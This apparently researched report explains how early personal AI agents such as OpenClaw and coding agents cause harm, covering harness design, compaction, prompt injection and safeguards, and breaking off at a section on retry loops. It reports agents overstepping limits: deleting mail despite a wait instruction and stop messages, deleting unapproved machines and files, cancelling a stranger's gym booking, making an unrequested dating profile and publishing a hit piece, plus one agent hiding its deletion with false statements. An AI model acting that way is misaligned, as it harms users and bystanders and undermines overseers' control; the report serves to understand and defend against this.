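# Unintended harms from early personal AI agents: how they fail and how the failures are found

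## What a personal AI agent is and how it can cause harm

A personal AI agent is a program that lets a language model act for one user on that user's computer and accounts. It reads mail, edits files, runs commands and sends messages itself, often while the user is doing something else, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves the reader to decide what to do next. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) compares OpenClaw, the best documented of these programs, to a digital secretary.

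Every such agent has two main parts. The language model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that feeds it text and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Most of the difference between an agent and a chatbot is therefore in the harness. People began connecting the first popular agents to their mailboxes when the harnesses were weeks or months old.

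### OpenClaw from November 2025 to version 2.0

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. The developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its Git history, the dated record of every change to the code. On 3 December the project became Clawdis, a "gateway for AI agents", and on 19 December, 25 days after the first version, its description changed to "Personal AI Assistant".

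The name changed to Clawdbot in early January 2026, to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw on 30 January. According to OpenClaw, the project dropped the name Clawdbot after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emailed about its trademark. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives Clawdbot as the original name and 29 January as the date of the last change, but the Git history is better evidence on both points.

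Suwansathit and colleagues report that the project passed 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within weeks of its January relaunch. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) later reported more than 330,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest, not installations. OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation gives a growth figure of 4.5 million "new claws" a week but does not define a claw.

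Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). Steinberger wrote at the time that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, and that this would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" (*OpenClaw and OpenAI*, 2026). The foundation now has full-time staff, while Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions from his position at OpenAI.

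Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. According to the release announcement, OpenClaw had published 106 earlier releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, and then none for nearly seven weeks. The team explained that the volume of work had become too much for both the software's foundation and its release process. The new version contained about half of all the contributions merged into the project, and 569 of its 933 contributors were new.

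### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "tidy my inbox" into Telegram. Telegram is a channel, a messaging service through which the agent receives orders. OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each channel. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and places it in a queue. The harness relies on Telegram to identify the sender correctly, so someone else who got into the user's Telegram account could give the agent orders.

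The queue belongs to the gateway, which authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts of the harness. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, one gateway serves one operator or a team whose members trust each other, so people who distrust each other need separate gateways. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. The label that separates conversations is used only to route messages and does not verify who sent them.

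The harness next assembles the text that the model will receive. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a base prompt, the instructions from skills, some standing files and any special settings for the run. The harness also includes earlier conversation. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a task, and it consists mostly of written instructions, with optional scripts. The harness treats skills as a trusted source of instructions, so a user who installs one is trusting whoever wrote it.

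All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. When a long conversation fills the window, the harness replaces older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* explains that the full transcript stays on disk but the model no longer sees the original messages. If the user wrote "never delete anything from my accountant" two hours earlier, the model still sees that instruction only if the summary includes it. The instruction is safer in one of the standing files, because the harness reloads those from disk.

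The assembled text then goes to the model. Most users rent the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so they trust that company with everything in the text, including private mail. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as find all messages older than a year. The model's output therefore determines what happens next, rather than the programmer's code as in ordinary software.

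The harness checks that a tool call has the right form before acting on it. This catches a missing field or a number where a date should be, but not a well-formed request to delete the wrong folder. OpenClaw can also compare a command with a list of permitted ones and ask the user to approve it, but for a single trusted operator it runs commands without asking by default. The project calls this an intentional choice for the user's convenience and "not a vulnerability by itself". In practice, the user trusts the model's judgement on every command, usually without having thought of it that way.

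Without further precautions, the command then runs directly on the user's machine, with full access to files and running programs. OpenClaw can instead run tools inside a sandbox, a confined environment meant to limit what a program can reach, but this is off by default. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", and the gateway always stays outside it. A sandbox around the computer's files also does little to protect the user's mailbox once the user has given the agent access to it.

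The result of the tool call goes back into the context window, and the model produces its next request. When the agent reads an inbox, this step puts text written by strangers in the same window as the user's instruction. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

Some of what happens in a conversation may carry over into later ones. OpenClaw stores its memory in plain text files, and its *Memory Overview* explains that the harness loads the long-term file and the notes from today and yesterday at the start of every private conversation. If the agent mistakenly notes while tidying this morning that "the user does not need old invoices", that note will be loaded again in tomorrow's private conversations.

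The developers say most failures here are "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". In an early case of this, on 3 December 2025, Steinberger's agent listed his home directory and posted the whole structure to a group chat. The developers advise operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and only then to think about the model, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate it.

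### Other agents with similar access

Several current products share OpenClaw's code. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's own models and a protected runtime, and Microsoft Scout uses OpenClaw technology for agents at work. NanoClaw, which was still current when its version 2.0 appeared, is a separate, smaller alternative. Running agents in containers, a common form of sandbox, is built into its design rather than optional. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is built much like OpenClaw, with a gateway, prompt assembly, skills, memory, and a component that summarises the middle of a conversation that has grown too long.

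Coding agents work on a programmer's project, but they also run commands on a real computer. The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code shows a trade-off that all these products face. The user can approve each command, which gives more control but interrupts more often, or let commands run unprompted inside a sandbox that restricts files and network connections. Browser agents operate web pages, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Even if they never touch a local file, they can buy, post or delete whatever a website allows the user to.

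The categories overlap a good deal. OpenClaw can control a browser, and many of its users use it to write code. The risk depends less on the product's label than on which accounts and files it can reach, and what checks the model's request must pass before it is carried out.

### Agent error, vulnerabilities and hostile content

Harm can start in three places: in the model's own choices, in the harness, or in material that someone else has written.

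Agent error is a harmful action that the agent takes without an attacker's involvement. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise old mail. The model classifies much of it as expired and deletes it. No single step looks like a malfunction, and nobody has to confirm each deletion, so the user finds out only after the mail is gone.

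A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules should forbid. The gateway might accept a connection that it ought to refuse, for instance. Security researchers and developers have a settled vocabulary for such flaws:

- An advisory is a published notice that describes a vulnerability, the versions affected and the repair.
- A CVE is a public catalogue number for one vulnerability, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
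- CVSS is a score from 0 to 10 for a vulnerability's technical severity, and it does not measure how often attackers use the flaw.

Hostile content can cause harm through the model even when the software is working as designed. In prompt injection, the agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to disclose private information. A malicious skill influences the model more directly, because the harness presents the skill's text as trusted instructions. The skill's scripts can also do damage themselves.

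Different failures can produce the same result. In a hypothetical case, Anna keeps ten years of tax papers in a folder called "Scans", and one morning the folder is gone. She may have asked her agent to free some disk space, and the model classified the scans as duplicates of files elsewhere, which would be agent error. Or a stranger may have bypassed the gateway's authentication and sent the deletion command himself, which would mean the harness had a vulnerability and the model may not have been involved. Or Anna may have asked for a summary of her new mail, and the model followed an instruction in one message to remove the folder. In each case, a program with permission to delete files deleted the folder, so Anna could not tell from a record of the command alone which of the three had happened.

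The right remedy depends on the cause of the harm. A developer can fix the authentication flaw, and Anna is safe from it once she updates. No comparable patch exists for a model that misinterprets a request, which Zheng and colleagues consider a structural problem of current models. Backups or a confirmation before each deletion would have helped Anna more than any update. The OpenClaw developers recommend defending against prompt injection by limiting what a manipulated model can access.

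People also disagree about the boundaries between categories. OpenClaw closes reports that show only a prompt injection, unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This reasoning is coherent, since the project never promised that the model would resist manipulation. Anna would find it less persuasive, because the project also chose the default that let the command run without her approval. These boundaries also affect which failures are counted. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 advisories against OpenClaw from ten weeks of early 2026, using a scheme that assumes an adversary at every stage and so excludes agent errors, even those that destroy a lot of data.

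### A capable model in an immature harness

Connecting a language model to a message relay creates a risk that neither poses separately. A model in a chat window can recommend deleting a folder but cannot delete it, and a badly written relay with access to nothing is only a nuisance. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of six agents of the OpenClaw family that found significant security weaknesses in all of them and showed the agents to be far riskier than the underlying models alone.

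This is partly because an agent needs access to be useful. The announcement of version 2.0 gives a harmless-looking example in which the user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt and answers him. To do this, it needs permission to search the user's email and send messages in the user's name. An agent without those permissions is safer but cannot do the job. Users who want more help will tend to grant more access and have little reason to revoke it afterwards.

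Adoption also moved faster than testing. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw became a prominent target while it lacked a mature process for handling reports of flaws. A new version came out every couple of days, so outside reviewers had little time to examine one before the next replaced it. Frequent releases do, however, deliver fixes quickly.

Anyone who takes control of an agent can do whatever the agent is permitted to do. The gateway connects all the other components, so an attacker who takes it over can reach each of them. A more capable model increases the potential harm because it can carry out long and complicated orders, including mistaken or malicious ones. It may also misread fewer requests and fall for fewer tricks, but it does not fix flaws in the harness.

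One could argue that these problems are not unique to agents. Web browsers and operating systems still need security fixes every month after decades of professional attention. A long list of advisories can be due as much to many people examining popular open-source code as to the code being bad. A human assistant with the password to a mailbox can also delete the wrong folder, believe a fraudulent email or steal.

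The objection is right that raw counts are poor evidence that OpenClaw is worse than other software, but it is weaker against the argument from inheritance. Developers of mature browsers put much of their effort into keeping web pages away from the user's files, whereas a personal agent is designed to combine outside messages with private files. The comparison with a human assistant holds for a single mistake, but an agent can delete thousands of messages before its user looks at the screen. Every copy of the same version of a harness also has the same flaws, unlike human assistants, whose weaknesses vary, though one patch fixes every copy whose owner installs it.

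## Deleted mail and files without any attacker

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue's job as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs is to make AI systems do what people intend. Nothing in the published accounts points to an attacker, so this is a case of agent error, and it soon became the best-known one.

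### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, a small one for testing, before she tried it on her real mail. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old messages in some other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

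The agent went ahead anyway. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots that Yue published, in which the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue told it not to do that. ITC.ua recounts that the agent carried on planning the deletion and that she then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

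When she asked what had happened, the agent replied that she was right to be upset. It also wrote a new rule into its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting.

In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. She also said that before the incident she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's standing files, but thought she might have missed one.

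Commenters on X argued that an order given in the chat was almost certain to disappear eventually, and that she should have put it in the memory file. One suspected that a leftover instruction to be proactive was to blame. They had seen only her screenshots of the session, and nobody has published an independent examination of the logs. The compaction explanation is therefore an inference, though a good one, made by a specialist who watched the session go wrong. OpenClaw keeps the full transcript on disk, so comparing it with the summary that replaced it could probably have settled the matter.

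According to ITC.ua, the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against compaction, because a model composes such an answer from the text in front of it at that moment, including Yue's complaint, and has no separate record of why it did something. A bigger problem for the explanation is that compaction cannot explain why the stop messages failed. Those messages were new, so they were not in the part of the conversation that the harness had already summarised.

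### How compaction can remove an instruction

Suppose an agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The user's instruction, including the condition that the agent wait for approval, takes up 30 of them. The agent then fetches the inbox in batches of a hundred messages, each batch adding 15,000 tokens. After 13 batches, the window is almost full, and nearly all of it is messages from other people.

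At this point the harness compacts the conversation, and a model writes a summary that might read: "The user wants the inbox cleaned up. Keep list so far: accountant, landlord, school. Processed back to 15 February." The summary is accurate, but it omits the condition that the agent should wait.

At the next step the model receives its standing instructions, this summary and the latest batch of mail. Given a clean-up job, a keep list and thousands of messages not on that list, the model can sensibly start deleting. Nothing crashes and no warning appears. If the window fills again, the harness summarises the summary, so a condition that survived the first round can still disappear in the second. Prohibitions are probably more at risk than tasks, because the user states a prohibition once, while every new batch of mail makes the task clear again.

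None of this happens on a small inbox, because the window never fills. Removing compaction would be a poor fix, because a long job would halt when the window was full. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) credits compaction with keeping that model's work coherent over long tasks.

Losing a prohibition from the summary matters more if the model assumes that anything not prohibited is allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that misbehaviour in coding work came partly from the model assuming it could do anything that nobody had "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". The accounts of Yue's case do not establish which model she used, so this may or may not apply to her.

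Models can also overstep while the instruction is still in their context. OpenAI described an internal case in which a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked. It picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

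A prohibition in the chat therefore works only if it is still in the context window, the model reads it as the user meant it, and the model gives it more weight than the task. Moving the rule to a memory file that the harness reloads addresses only the first condition. Yue's agent afterwards wrote itself a "hard rule", but this was still text that a model had to interpret.

A permission that the harness enforces is checked outside the model at every request, so it does not depend on what the model has in its context window. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her mailbox but not to delete from it, the mail service would have refused any deletion request, however the model worded it.

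### Why a stop message may not stop anything

Most of the system treats a typed "stop" as an ordinary message, not as an emergency button. The message waits in the gateway's queue, and the model receives it only when the harness next assembles its input. If the agent has just started a script that deletes ten thousand files, the script will run to the end because it does not check for chat messages. Requests that have already reached a mail server will also go through, even if the agent is then shut down.

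Even when the message reaches the model in time, the model receives it as text and may respond badly. Yue's two messages may have waited in a queue, or the model may have received them and carried on. The published screenshots do not show which happened.

A harness can avoid both problems by checking for a stop command itself and ending the run without involving the model. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told Yue OpenClaw does this for a plain "stop". If they were right, "STOP OPENCLAW" may have failed because of the extra word. Requiring exact wording makes a stop command unreliable in an emergency, since people in a panic do not look up the syntax. Killing the processes worked because the operating system can end a program without waiting for it to respond.

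Agents can also delete files faster than a user can react. In a case from September 2026, described below, an agent's script removed about 540 files a second, so a user who took five seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 2,700. Some users are not watching at all. In *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user recalls directing an agent remotely while travelling. He was about to board his flight home when the agent reported that a folder was empty. He assumed this was a bug, and five hours later found that tax returns, photographs and part of the operating system were gone.

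### Erased disks and project folders

There were similar reports about coding agents before OpenClaw existed. The most cited is from July 2025 and concerns Replit, a company that offers programming tools in the browser. Windows Central says Replit's agent deleted a company's "code base" during a 12-day experiment, then made false statements that hid what it had done. Most other accounts say it deleted a database, so the details may be unreliable. The case still shows that the problem was publicly known months before people began connecting agents to their personal mail.

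In February 2026, in the same week as Yue's post, a Reddit user reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had erased a whole disk. He had asked for a script to remove the temporary folders that Python creates. According to *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026), the script passed its deletion command from one Windows command interpreter to another, and the two treat the backslash differently. The script used a backslash to mark the quotation marks around the folder's name, but the second interpreter read that backslash as the location to delete. On Windows, a lone backslash means the top level of the current drive.

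The script had also turned off confirmation prompts, so it deleted everything on the drive, including project files, without warning. The user recovered some of the data from backups, according to Gizmochina (2026).

Accounts differ on who ran the command. ITdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* reports that the developer ran it and partly blames him, but also reports that Codex acknowledged a "destructive error". If he did run it, a chatbot that only wrote the script could have caused the same loss.

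OpenAI had warned in its system card for that model, published about two weeks earlier, that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. But the remedy it described addressed a different mistake. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. That teaches a model to respect other people's changes, but not how two Windows interpreters read a backslash.

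More reports followed in March in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, where one user described losing more than 370 gigabytes and another about 700. Several had asked for a small task, such as clearing unneeded files from a project folder. Most had turned on Full Access, a mode without the usual restrictions, but one reported the same result under default permissions after an error message about the sandbox. An OpenAI support representative asked for logs and later wrote that the team was aware and working on improvements. The first user could not supply any logs, probably because they had been deleted too.

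OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in July, after the release of GPT-5.6. The investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted nearly all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos reported that it had deleted his entire production database. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, confirmed "a handful" of deletions. To set up a temporary folder, the model tried to redirect the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, but it made an error and deleted the home folder itself. Sottiaux called it an honest mistake, and OpenAI promised more safeguards and a full review.

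Models from more than one company have made this mistake. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity lost everything on drive C, and the agent's explanation, quoted in the forum thread *CRITICAL BUG*, again involved a misread character that pointed to the top of the drive. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a similar loss with one of Anthropic's models to a clash between variables.

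The September case also involved Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer wrote in a Reddit post, which has since disappeared, that the agent had deleted 48,218 of his live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had given it eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock options and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. For the last, it had to clear out an old test copy of the project and build a new one.

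The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live files. Claude Code wrote its own clean-up script and included a precaution against following links. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the precaution covered only symbolic links, which are a different kind of pointer, so the script followed the junctions. It removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy.

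The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which held earlier versions that the developer might have used to restore his work. An index of 7,221 file paths survived, but the stored contents of those files were gone. The agent then addressed him by name: "stop and read this. I broke something."

All of this comes from the developer's own account and the logs he posted. The press coverage includes no reply from Anthropic. The technical explanation is specific and consistent, which makes it more credible, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

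If the account is right, the cause differs from the one Yue proposed. Nothing suggests that the model had lost the instruction to spare the originals. It wrote a script that was meant to follow the instruction but didn't. The Codex cases look similar, in that the model had a reasonable aim and made an error in carrying it out. Human programmers make this kind of error too, though they usually notice before as many files are at risk.

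### How little a clean trial period proves

Yue trusted the agent because it had worked for weeks. Suppose she had run it 30 times on the toy inbox without a failure. If each run has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^30. The highest failure rate compatible with her record at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, which is about 9.5%.

By the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 30 trials, that is 10%. An agent that ruins one inbox in twenty would still pass all 30 trials about 21% of the time. She would have needed about 300 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1%.

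Even that holds only if the trials resemble later use, and Yue's did not. If the toy inbox never filled the context window, none of her trials tested the situation that she believes caused the damage, and three thousand more runs on the same inbox would not have tested it either.

Long jobs raise the risk in another way, by giving the agent more opportunities to do harm. An agent with a 0.1% chance of doing harm at each action would complete a ten-action job harmlessly 99% of the time, and 30 such jobs in a row about 74% of the time. In a job of 1,000 actions, the same agent would have a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of doing no harm, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one harmful action.

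This second calculation assumes that actions are independent, but in practice they often are not. Once an instruction has dropped out of the summary, every later deletion is likely to be wrong. If harmful actions come in bursts of a hundred, the same average rate gives only about a 1% chance of any harm in a job of 1,000 actions, but that harm would be a hundred deleted messages instead of one. Yue's experience looks more like a burst. A user with such an agent could go a long time without seeing a fault and then lose a lot within a minute.

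### Which safeguards would have helped

A confirmation step enforced in code would very probably have saved Yue's mail. The harness would have held the first bulk deletion until she pressed a button, whether or not the model still had her instruction. She was looking at her phone and would have refused. OpenAI has trained GPT-5.6 to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation, which is useful but, unlike a check in code, depends on the model applying the policy correctly.

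The same step would have been much less useful to the developer with the 614 junctions. He would have seen a request to clear the old test copy, which he wanted, and approved it. Reading the command would not have helped the owner of the erased disk much either, because it named the right folder and the second interpreter changed its meaning afterwards. A useful confirmation would show which folder the command will actually affect and how many files are in it. People can answer a question like "Delete 55,550 files, most of them outside the test copy?"

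Confirmations also become less effective with repetition, because someone who approves forty harmless commands in an afternoon will tend to approve the next one without reading it. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a compromise added to Codex in July 2026, which lets the agent read without asking but requires the user's consent before it writes.

A limit on bulk actions would have worked well in the mailbox case. If the harness lets an agent trash twenty messages and then makes it wait, a misunderstanding affects only twenty messages. The hard part is deciding where to count the actions. Claude Code's script reached the harness as a single request, so a limit on the number of requests would have let all 55,550 deletions through. For files, the operating system or a sandbox has to enforce the limit.

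A sandbox that confines the agent to the project folder should have prevented the erased disk and the deleted home folders, and Codex has one by default. It may not have helped with the junctions, because the live files and the test copy could well have both been inside the area the agent was allowed to change.

OpenAI also widened a filter that blocks destructive commands regardless of what the user has approved. According to Vaughan, it did so on 16 July, two days after the first reports of deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol. The filter matches patterns in the command's text, so it can catch a direct command to delete the home folder. But it has little to match in a custom Python script, or in a command that looks ordinary until a second interpreter misreads it.

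Of the possible fixes, making deletion reversible offers the most benefit for the inconvenience it causes. Yue's agent apparently moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them. Shumer's agent, however, used a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

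A harness could redirect deletions to a holding area, but many do so only in part. Claude Code's undo feature covers changes made with the agent's own editing tools. It does not cover files the agent deletes, moves or copies through shell commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*. The September deletion ran through a script, so the feature would not have restored the files.

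Backups protect against deletion whatever the cause, provided the agent cannot reach them. One user in the Codex thread lost his documents, music and program settings, but he had copies of everything and the incident took up about six hours of his time. Another user reported that the agent had gone on to wipe a second internal disk, so a copy on a drive that the agent can write to offers little protection.

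The same goes for the local Git repository in the September case. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) notes that version history stored next to the files can be deleted along with them. A copy on a remote server would have survived. Backups can restore data, but they cannot take back an email the agent has sent.

For a private user, the first priority seems to be keeping backups out of the agent's reach, because they cover every deletion described here. The second seems to be withholding permission to delete wherever the job does not need it. Confirmations help most with mail and least with scripts.

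### Were these simply user mistakes?

Many people who read these stories blamed the users. According to a Reddit bot's summary of the discussion, commenters on the September case saw "a major skill issue", mainly because the developer had no remote copy of his work. In the Antigravity thread, someone argued that anyone who gives an agent full access is fully responsible for the result. Yue called her own case a "rookie mistake" and admitted she had been overconfident.

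The critics are right about backups. Disks fail and laptops get stolen, so a project of 48,000 files should have a second copy whether or not an agent works on it. Users who turn off a sandbox also accept a risk that the makers warn about.

The critics' argument is weaker on what the users asked for. Yue explicitly told the agent to wait, and the September developer told the agent to leave his originals alone. It is hard to call it a mistake to expect a product to follow such clear instructions. OpenAI did not take the critics' view either. Techzine reported that Sottiaux described the deletions as undesirable even when a user deliberately runs the model without its safety mechanisms.

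Some users removed the restrictions because they made the agent inconvenient to use. One contributor to the Codex thread had turned on Full Access because the agent could not create files inside the sandbox without a workaround. He lost about 240 gigabytes of data the next day.

When Shumer's report appeared, Lemos defended the model in an internal discussion and blamed the loss on the user's configuration, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*. He changed his mind a few days later, when he lost his own database in what he described as exactly the same way.

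Blaming the user also does little to prevent the next case. Yue, who works on alignment professionally, had tested the agent for weeks and searched its files for risky instructions. Most people who install a personal agent will do less. Steinberger wanted to build one that even his mother could use, and users like her should not need to know what compaction is before letting an agent sort their mail.

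## Actions the user never asked for and runaway loops

Most of the users who lost mail or files had asked the agent to do something with them, and it did the job badly. Other agents have taken actions that nobody requested, such as cancelling a stranger's booking or publishing an attack on a named person. These actions often harmed someone who had never installed an agent, while the agent's owner lost little.

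Actions the user never asked for usually begin with a broad goal. A user who tells an agent "Get me into the Thursday class" at a gym hasn't specified whether it should stick to the booking form or may also send requests straight to the server behind it. A human assistant would decide using some idea of how people behave there, whereas a model chooses whatever its training makes likely. The model can act on that choice because the user has already connected the account, perhaps for an earlier errand.

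*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that let OpenClaw start work without a message from the user. A heartbeat prompts the model to go through a checklist, every 30 minutes by default, and a cron job runs a task at a set time. Both are useful for a morning briefing, but they also mean the agent may be running while its user sleeps, so a mistake made overnight can continue until morning.

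### A stranger's place on a gym's waiting list

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He had asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 according to Willison, to book a popular morning class at his gym. The agent soon told him it could book him in far beyond the gym's limit. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the website showed members the limit but the underlying system did not enforce it.

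Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent replied that the system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation, that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and that it had moved Andrew to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not. It apologised and, at his request, wrote an email warning the software's supplier.

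Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and cancelling a booking was one way to find out. This would have been a harmless test on a copy of the booking system, but the agent did it on the live system and somebody lost their place. The agent could have just reported that the check seemed to be missing. Andrew learned of the cancellation only because the agent told him. Nobody has publicly identified the person who lost the place, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone explained to them what had happened.

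Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but much of the story remains unconfirmed. The press accounts all rely on ABC's report, and none cites logs from the booking system. The software company told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*. Andrew later declined to talk to the BBC and deleted his own blog post about the episode, which apparently dated from April. Some readers became suspicious because a detector rated the post as AI-written, but this is weak evidence against his story, since Andrew has an agent write his emails and may well have used it for the post too.

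A later experiment makes Andrew's story more believable. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) summarises a test in which the company Aikido Security built an imitation booking site with the same two weaknesses and ran the same model on OpenClaw. The agent got round the booking limit in 9 of 10 runs, and in 2 it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the cancellation rate is wide, from about 3% to 56%, but the test shows that this model on OpenClaw can do what Andrew described when a site has these weaknesses.

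The person who lost the place would have little recourse. Andrew had asked only for a place in a gym class, and IBTimes UK points out that the Australian offences that might apply require proof that the accused knew the access or change was unauthorised.

### An unrequested dating profile

Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as the social network Moltbook. According to press reports from February 2026, he later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches. Luo said he had not explicitly told it to do this and that the profile did not represent him authentically.

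His instruction to explore platforms for agents was broad, and the agent was following it when it explored MoltMatch. But he had not agreed to let it present him to strangers as someone looking for a partner, and those strangers presumably had no way of knowing that.

The story rests on Luo's account. It is unclear from the coverage whether the agent found MoltMatch on its own, whether a post on Moltbook pointed it there, or whether Luo had approved something in passing and forgotten it. The news agency AFP also found at least one prominent MoltMatch profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without the model's consent. Either a person or an agent could have chosen those photographs.

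### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. According to Willison, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement in February 2026, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the proposal because the project requires a human who can show that they understand the change.

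The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched the web for personal information about him and mixed what it found with invented details. It later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh then compiled the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was producing the activity, but it does not rule out a person sending the agent a single instruction in the eighth hour.

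The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the arrangement as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about it often. It scheduled its own reminders to check for replies. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

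The agent's personality came from one of OpenClaw's standing files, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Compaction does not remove such files, so all of this text stayed in the model's context, but the combative parts seem to have had more influence.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh was the victim and is well informed, but nobody can check these estimates because there are no logs beyond GitHub. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. The operator also wrote in the statement, "I did tell it what to say", presumably leaving out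 a "not".

The operator had taken one sensible precaution by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh, because publishing blog posts was part of the agent's job. Users choose most of the safeguards on a personal agent, and they have the strongest reasons to choose ones that protect themselves.

### Retry loops and what they cost

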